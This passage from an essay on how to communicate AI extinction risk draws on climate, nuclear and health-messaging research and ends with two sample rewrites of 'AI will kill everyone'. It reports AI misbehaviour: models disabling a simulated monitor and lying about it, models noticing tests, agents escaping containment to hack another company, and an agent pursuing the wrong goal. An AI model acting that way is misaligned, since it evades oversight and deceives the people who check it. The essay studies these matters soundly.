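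Later studies also suggest that politicians influence public opinion on climate change. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012), in *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern followed the economy and the positions of political leaders much more closely than extreme weather or the release of scientific information. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, analysed decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican sceptics. They concluded that many Republicans had turned against climate action in reaction to Democrats, not just by following their own leaders.

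If that is right, a cue from one party can push the other party's supporters in the opposite direction. Liberals' growing fear of AI under a president who promotes it could be the same reaction Republicans had on climate, with the parties reversed.

None of these studies cleanly separated party cues from alarming language, and the two often arrived together. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), for example, was an alarming message from a former Democratic presidential candidate. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that raised the salience of an issue, but Republicans may also have taken it as a sign that climate change was a Democratic issue. The parties had begun to divide on climate change years before the film, so it can't have started the split. The climate evidence supports party cues better than alarm as the main cause, though it can't show that alarm was harmless.

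### "The Day After" and the fear of nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that showed cities burning and survivors dying of radiation sickness. Around 100 million people watched it, probably the largest single audience for a depiction of annihilation up to then. This makes the film a tempting precedent for people who want to warn about AI.

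Trippenbach and colleagues argue against extinction messages about AI, but they accept that *The Day After* changed opinion and policy. Studies from the time offer weaker evidence that the film changed opinion. William Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, compared national polls from just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in views on nuclear weapons and defence. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, found that the film more clearly affected how much people thought about nuclear war than which policies they favoured.

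The film may have come too late to change many minds. Hundreds of thousands of people had demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for an end to the arms race, and most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Those protests are a better argument for frightening messages than the film is, because they show that huge numbers of people can campaign against a threat to civilisation. The protesters had a specific demand, and governments had signed arms treaties before.

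The film did affect Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film was at most one of several things that pushed him towards negotiation. The same diary entry stressed the need for a deterrent, and new American missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast. A war scare that November and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also came between the film and the treaty.

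Reagan faced the same threat as everyone else who watched the film, but he had far more of what Witte calls efficacy, because he could contact Soviet leaders directly.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the film's supposed success to memory. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This could well be part of why nuclear war seemed real, but the researchers didn't test it. The film's audience was American, and the bombing they describe destroyed cities in Europe and Asia. Most viewers under 40 had no memory of the war. If personal memory was decisive, older viewers and veterans should have reacted much more strongly than the young.

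### Terror management theory and its failed replications

Terror management theory holds that people who are reminded of their own death protect themselves from anxiety by clinging to their culture's values and to whatever gives them self-esteem. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to predict that most people will notice a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. On this view, the message would fail even if it came with an excellent plan for preventing extinction.

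Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 American judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that thinking about death had made the judges harsher towards someone who broke their culture's rules. Hundreds of experiments followed, and most reported effects in line with terror management theory.

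Larger tests have not supported terror management theory. In *Many Labs 4* (Richard Klein and colleagues, 2022), 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which reminders of death made Americans favour an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. With 1,550 participants, they couldn't reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Two preregistered experiments by Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the theory's central effect. Defenders replied that the effect appears in *Many Labs 4* if one counts only the laboratories that recruited as many people as planned. That may be a fair complaint about one project, but an effect that depends on such choices is a poor basis for predicting how the public will respond to a warning.

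The fear experiments test terror management theory more directly, since people in 89 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined had read messages that used the word "death". The researchers checked three of the theory's predictions and found support for none of them.

Their figures support the theory slightly more than that verdict suggests. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a strict rule, counting two results as different only if their margins of error didn't overlap. By a rough calculation, an ordinary test would have found this difference significant. But the messages that mentioned death may have differed in other ways, and with so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. Even if this one is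 real, it shows that mentioning death weakened the messages, not that people rejected them.

Those messages were also about a person's own death, usually from something like smoking or AIDS. Nobody knows whether people find the prospect of everyone's death more threatening than the prospect of their own, or so remote that it hardly reminds them of death.

A low sense of efficacy is a likelier explanation than fear of death for the poor performance of extinction messages in the American and British tests, although those tests weren't designed to distinguish between the two.

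### How AI differs from the other dangers

Most people know someone who has had cancer, and many have been through a flood or a heatwave, but AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind the warnings describe. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and that for an AI takeover they have only films such as *The Terminator* to draw on. The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a real event to think about, but it was far less serious than the catastrophes in the warnings.

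This makes it hard to know which failure to expect. People who find the threat unreal will stop at the first step of Witte's model, as people did with radon, while those who find it real but hopeless will reach the last step and avoid the subject. Polls can't distinguish the two groups, because both might say that extinction is likely and then leave AI off their list of priorities. A more vivid warning could help with the first group but make matters worse with the second.

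Experts also disagree far more about the danger of AI than about the dangers in most of this research. Doctors agree that tetanus is dangerous, and climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. AI experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe run from practically zero to 99%, so a reader frightened by a warning about AI can find a distinguished scientist who says there is nothing to fear.

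Expert disagreement about AI risk also changes what counts as a successful warning. Researchers can fairly call it denial when a smoker dismisses a warning about lung cancer, because the warning is true. But someone who dismisses a warning that AI will kill everyone by 2030 may be protecting themselves from fear, or may have weighed the evidence and sided with the sceptics. A study that scored every rejection as defensive would be assuming that the warning is true, which experts dispute.

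The most important difference is probably that AI catastrophe has no obvious remedy. One tetanus message in the experiments told readers that the vaccine was the "single most efficacious measure" against the disease, and nobody can honestly say that about any measure against AI catastrophe. People who worry about extinction can easily sign a petition or write to a senator, but Bigsby and Albarracín found that a fear message is more effective when it says an action works, not when it says the action is easy. Even experts who agree about the danger disagree on whether the remedy is a pause, a treaty or better technical research.

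Climate campaigners had a similar problem and tried to solve it by giving individuals something to do. Environmental agencies promoted carbon footprint calculators, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison of methods, found that this kind of feedback did not change behaviour. A small personal task may not persuade people that they can affect a global problem.

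For AI, the belief that matters may be that people can stop the threat together and that their institutions would follow through. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on a forum for people in effective altruism, applies this idea to legislators, using Witte's model. It predicts that politicians who think AI is dangerous but don't trust their regulatory tools will put off decisions or make symbolic ones. The essay has no data, and its historical cases, from railways to financial derivatives, could fit other explanations. But it identifies a real gap in the research. The participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments were about 23 on average, and most of the messages were about their own health. Hardly any of them were in a position to write laws, as some of the people now hearing about extinction from AI are.

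## How to describe AI risk accurately and usefully

People who talk publicly about AI risk may want their audience to judge the danger correctly or to do something about it. These aims can conflict, though people often assume that the first leads to the second. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will end humanity or permanently disempower it. She then reads that half of the researchers in a large survey put that chance at 5% or less, and lowers her own estimate to 20%. She is probably better informed, but she is also less likely to join a protest.

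Health research suggests treating raising trust in science and changing what people intend to do as separate aims. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* combined experiments with 3,761 people that raised participants' trust in science, but their intentions to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated didn't change.

The table lists the practices that probably serve each aim. The last column is mostly judgement, because hardly any experiments on AI have measured what people did.

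| Practice | Helping people judge the risk | Moving people to act |
|---|---|---|
| State the event, the period and the conditions | Essential | Helps if people can picture the event |
| Give a number or range with its source | Essential | May discourage people if the number is small |
| Report expert disagreement | Essential | Gives people a reason to wait |
| Separate what has happened from forecasts | Essential | Real events help, but they are less dramatic than the forecasts |
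| Explain how the harm would come about | Essential | Helps if the explanation is short |
| Name an available action | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Choose a source the audience trusts | Helps if the source is also right | Helps people believe the message, but may not be enough |

The aims conflict most over small numbers and disagreement. A campaigner has an obvious reason to leave both out, and a reader needs both.

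### The event, the period and the conditions

"Catastrophic" can mean very different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it for harm that affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Under California's SB 53, just over 50 deaths or serious injuries can qualify. A legislator and a researcher could agree that a catastrophe is likely while thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

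An estimate of AI risk needs to state its conditions as well as the event. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will build superintelligence by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would cause extinction if they did. The overall chance of extinction by this route is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. That person could honestly quote either 25% or 10%, but a listener who misses the "if" could easily mistake the 25% for the overall chance.

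### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

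The researchers ran three more experiments and combined the results. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the estimate alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague admission of uncertainty reduced it somewhat. Calling the figure "estimated" had no effect on trust, but mostly because readers didn't notice that the word signalled uncertainty. One of the experiments was about migration, a subject that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

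Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

These figures described the present, but most statements about AI catastrophe concern the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested projections in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first showed COVID-19 hospitalisation rates to 10,519 people in 12 countries, then current and projected death figures to 2,309 people in Britain. Giving a range again had little effect on trust, even for projections, while stating uncertainty without numbers could reduce trust in both the figures and their source.

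The findings are not entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In older studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25% to 49% of people thought ranges made officials seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought ranges made them seem dishonest or incompetent.

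A bigger problem is that statisticians calculated most of these ranges from data, while the range for an AI catastrophe, from almost zero to 99%, is a collection of expert opinions. Readers may react to it quite differently. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* treats disagreement among experts as a separate kind of uncertainty and reports that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. It also describes a Canadian study about a fictitious microbe in tap water that experts disagreed about. People trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

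The best guess from this research is that a speaker will lose less trust by saying "half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey said 5% or less" than by saying "the risk is highly uncertain". The first statement also gives the listener much more information.

### Words such as "likely"

Many official bodies express probabilities in words and define those words in a table. For the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a chance of 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares these definitions with those of other bodies, including the European Food Safety Authority, whose "likely" stops at 90%, and NATO, whose "likely" starts at 60%.

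Readers don't follow the tables very well. The food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people who read the IPCC's terms take high probabilities to be lower than the scientists meant, and low ones to be higher. Giving readers the table helped only slightly.

Professionals also differ in what they mean by "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Perhaps that is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ski, since an 8% chance of being buried is far too high. Similarly, a person might call a 10% chance of extinction "likely" because it is so much more than anyone would accept.

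Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether adding numbers helps people understand phrases such as "very unlikely", using the definitions of American intelligence agencies. Some of the 924 participants saw the numbers in brackets beside the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others had to click or hover to see them, or saw no numbers. Only the brackets improved understanding much. Descriptions of AI risk should therefore give the number in the same sentence as the word, because "unlikely" could cover both a 1% and a 30% chance of extinction, and most people would want their government to treat those very differently.

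### Disagreement and missing steps

Most researchers who have answered surveys neither predict extinction nor dismiss it, so a report should describe the spread of answers and identify those two views as extremes. A journalist who quotes one expert from each extreme can lead readers to think that the field is split between them. Writing that "scientists warn of extinction" wrongly implies a consensus.

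A useful description of AI risk should also explain what the disagreement is about. Yann LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe near zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, but these estimates are almost useless to a reader on their own. Their reasons, found in the transcripts that Koçak and colleagues analysed, are more informative. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. A reader can think about whether defences will keep up, and watch for evidence either way.

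Speakers often leave out the causal steps that listeners need most. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers on the podcast left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of their factual ones. Listeners may therefore hear that AI is improving quickly and that everyone could die, but not how the first would lead to the second.

A small experiment can supply one of the missing steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal. The experiment was harmless, but it shows how a system can work well in training and then do something its makers never intended.

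### The International AI Safety Report as a model

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype. A text that both have reviewed is less likely to exaggerate in one direction.

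Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk best when they separate kinds of evidence. They write that there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while evidence about future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In the chapter on loss of control, they first explain that AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They then report laboratory results, such as models that disabled a simulated monitoring system after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about it. They conclude that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. They also list the gaps in the evidence for each main topic.

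Bengio and colleagues express uncertainty about the pace of AI progress in two ways. First, they report forecasts from two groups. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Reporting both is better than averaging them to 14%, because the average would hide the disagreement between the groups. Second, they present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible but don't say how probable each one is, so a reader can't tell whether a stall has a 5% or a 40% chance.

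The treatment of extinction is weaker. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find it plausible and others find it implausible, and they usefully trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. But "some" could mean 3% of experts or 60%. They may have left out survey figures because the results are so sensitive to wording, which is a respectable reason. Without figures, though, readers have to guess the percentage, and their guesses will probably match what they already believed.

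The findings also aged quickly. The evidence stops in December 2025, and one heading in the chapter on loss of control says that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible". *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, describes agents that had escaped containment and "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". Anyone who quotes the February conclusion about existing systems should therefore give its date.

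Bengio's speech also shows how one person can pursue both aims separately. The *International AI Safety Report* contains no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair. At the Security Council, Bengio spoke of an "unprecedented threat", said that companies had "no convincing technical solutions" and called for action. Because the report and the advocacy are separate, a government that rejects Bengio's politics can still use the evidence.

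Bengio also co-chairs a newer UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) says that members broadly agree on the findings but need not endorse every point. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is accurate, but it would be equally true if the chance of such harm were 0.1% or 50%. It is an argument for caution but gives little help in judging the size of the risk.

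### "AI will kill everyone", rewritten twice

The statement "AI will kill everyone" contains no date, conditions, source or explanation, and it presents a disputed forecast as a certainty. The two rewrites below are untested illustrations.

This version is meant to inform:

AI could kill everyone, but experts disagree about how likely that is. It might happen if companies built systems that were far more capable than people, pursued goals nobody intended, and had enough access to computers and money to stop anyone from correcting them. In February 2026, an international group of experts concluded that AI couldn't yet do this. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's computers. Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question gave a 5% chance or less that AI will wipe out humanity, or leave it permanently powerless, within 100 years.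 Some well-known experts put the chance at almost zero, and at least one puts it at 99%.

"Could" replaces "will" because no evidence supports certainty. The second sentence gives the causal path and its conditions, so readers can consider which condition seems doubtful. The next two sentences date the assessment and the event separately because the event happened later. The survey figure comes with the year, the group surveyed, the period covered and the outcome, which includes people surviving but being disempowered. The extremes come last so that they don't look like the two main camps.

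This version has more than a hundred words, compared with four in the bare statement, so hardly anyone will put it on a placard.

The second version is meant to mobilise:

> In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company. AI companies are racing to build far more powerful systems, and some of their own researchers warn that AI could kill us all. Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, want the government to test the most powerful AI for signs that people could lose control of it. You can call your senators this week and ask them to support those tests.

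It starts with the break-in because people can picture it, and because focus groups responded better to the story than to warnings from company heads. It still mentions extinction and names the people who fear it as the source. Mentioning both parties may stop readers from assuming the proposal belongs to the other side. The last sentence names one action, a time and a person to contact, because frightened people respond better when they have something to do that might work.

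The message includes no promise that the tests would prevent a catastrophe, although one would probably make it more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A campaigner can honestly say little more than that testing would improve the chances of finding a problem.

The mobilising version also leaves out the survey and the experts who think extinction is very unlikely. Each of its sentences is true, but a reader could conclude that most researchers expect extinction. The campaigner could partly solve this by linking to the longer version, or by quoting its figures when asked in conversation how likely extinction is.

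### Three objections

People who think extinction is likely can object that careful wording hides what they believe. Climate science offers some support for this objection. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should routinely report findings that are "more likely than not", the standard that courts often use, rather than mainly those that meet a stricter standard. If readers also take high probabilities to be closer to 50% than the writer meant, a scientist who writes "very likely" will sound less worried than she is.

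But accuracy doesn't require a mild conclusion. A speaker could say, "I think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Most researchers who have answered surveys think that's much less likely, and I'll explain why I disagree." This states the belief at full strength and tells listeners it is a minority view. It doesn't entirely answer the objection, because if the speaker is right and those researchers are wrong, an accurate summary of expert opinion will leave people too calm. Better arguments or new evidence might fix that, but different wording can't.

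Another worry is that a campaign that starts by talking about jobs could win support for rules that do nothing about catastrophe. Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people didn't intend) and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. A tax on automation might help people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't keep a misaligned system under control or stop a terrorist from using AI to design a virus.

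The best reply is to choose a concrete harm with the same cause as the feared catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is easy to picture and is a small case of people losing control of AI, so rules that would have prevented it might also help with larger cases. A campaigner can also name the rule in the message, as the mobilising version does, so that supporters know what they are supporting. Choosing a concrete harm works less well for people whose main fear is of something that hasn't yet happened on a small scale.

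The objection about trust is harder to answer. If a campaign talks about children because a test showed that this persuades people, and a leaked memo then reveals that its staff care only about extinction, parents will reasonably feel used. About a quarter of Americans already think AI leaders' warnings of extinction are marketing. None of the tests of AI messages measured whether people trusted the campaigners less after learning how they had chosen their words, so nobody knows how much trust campaigns lose this way.

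Choosing an example because the audience will understand it isn't deceitful. A reasonable rule is that speakers should be willing to tell the audience why they chose their message. This allows a speaker to say "I started with the break-in because extinction is hard to imagine," but it excludes a message whose speaker would have to admit "I talked about your electricity bill because you wouldn't have cared about my real concern." It also excludes messages that rely on the audience's mistakes.

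Researchers could also use message testing to find which descriptions of AI risk inform people accurately. They could show people several descriptions, then ask what AI has already done, what experts fear and how likely those experts think it is. The description that produces the most correct answers might not be the one that collects the most signatures, and it would be useful to know how much the two differ.
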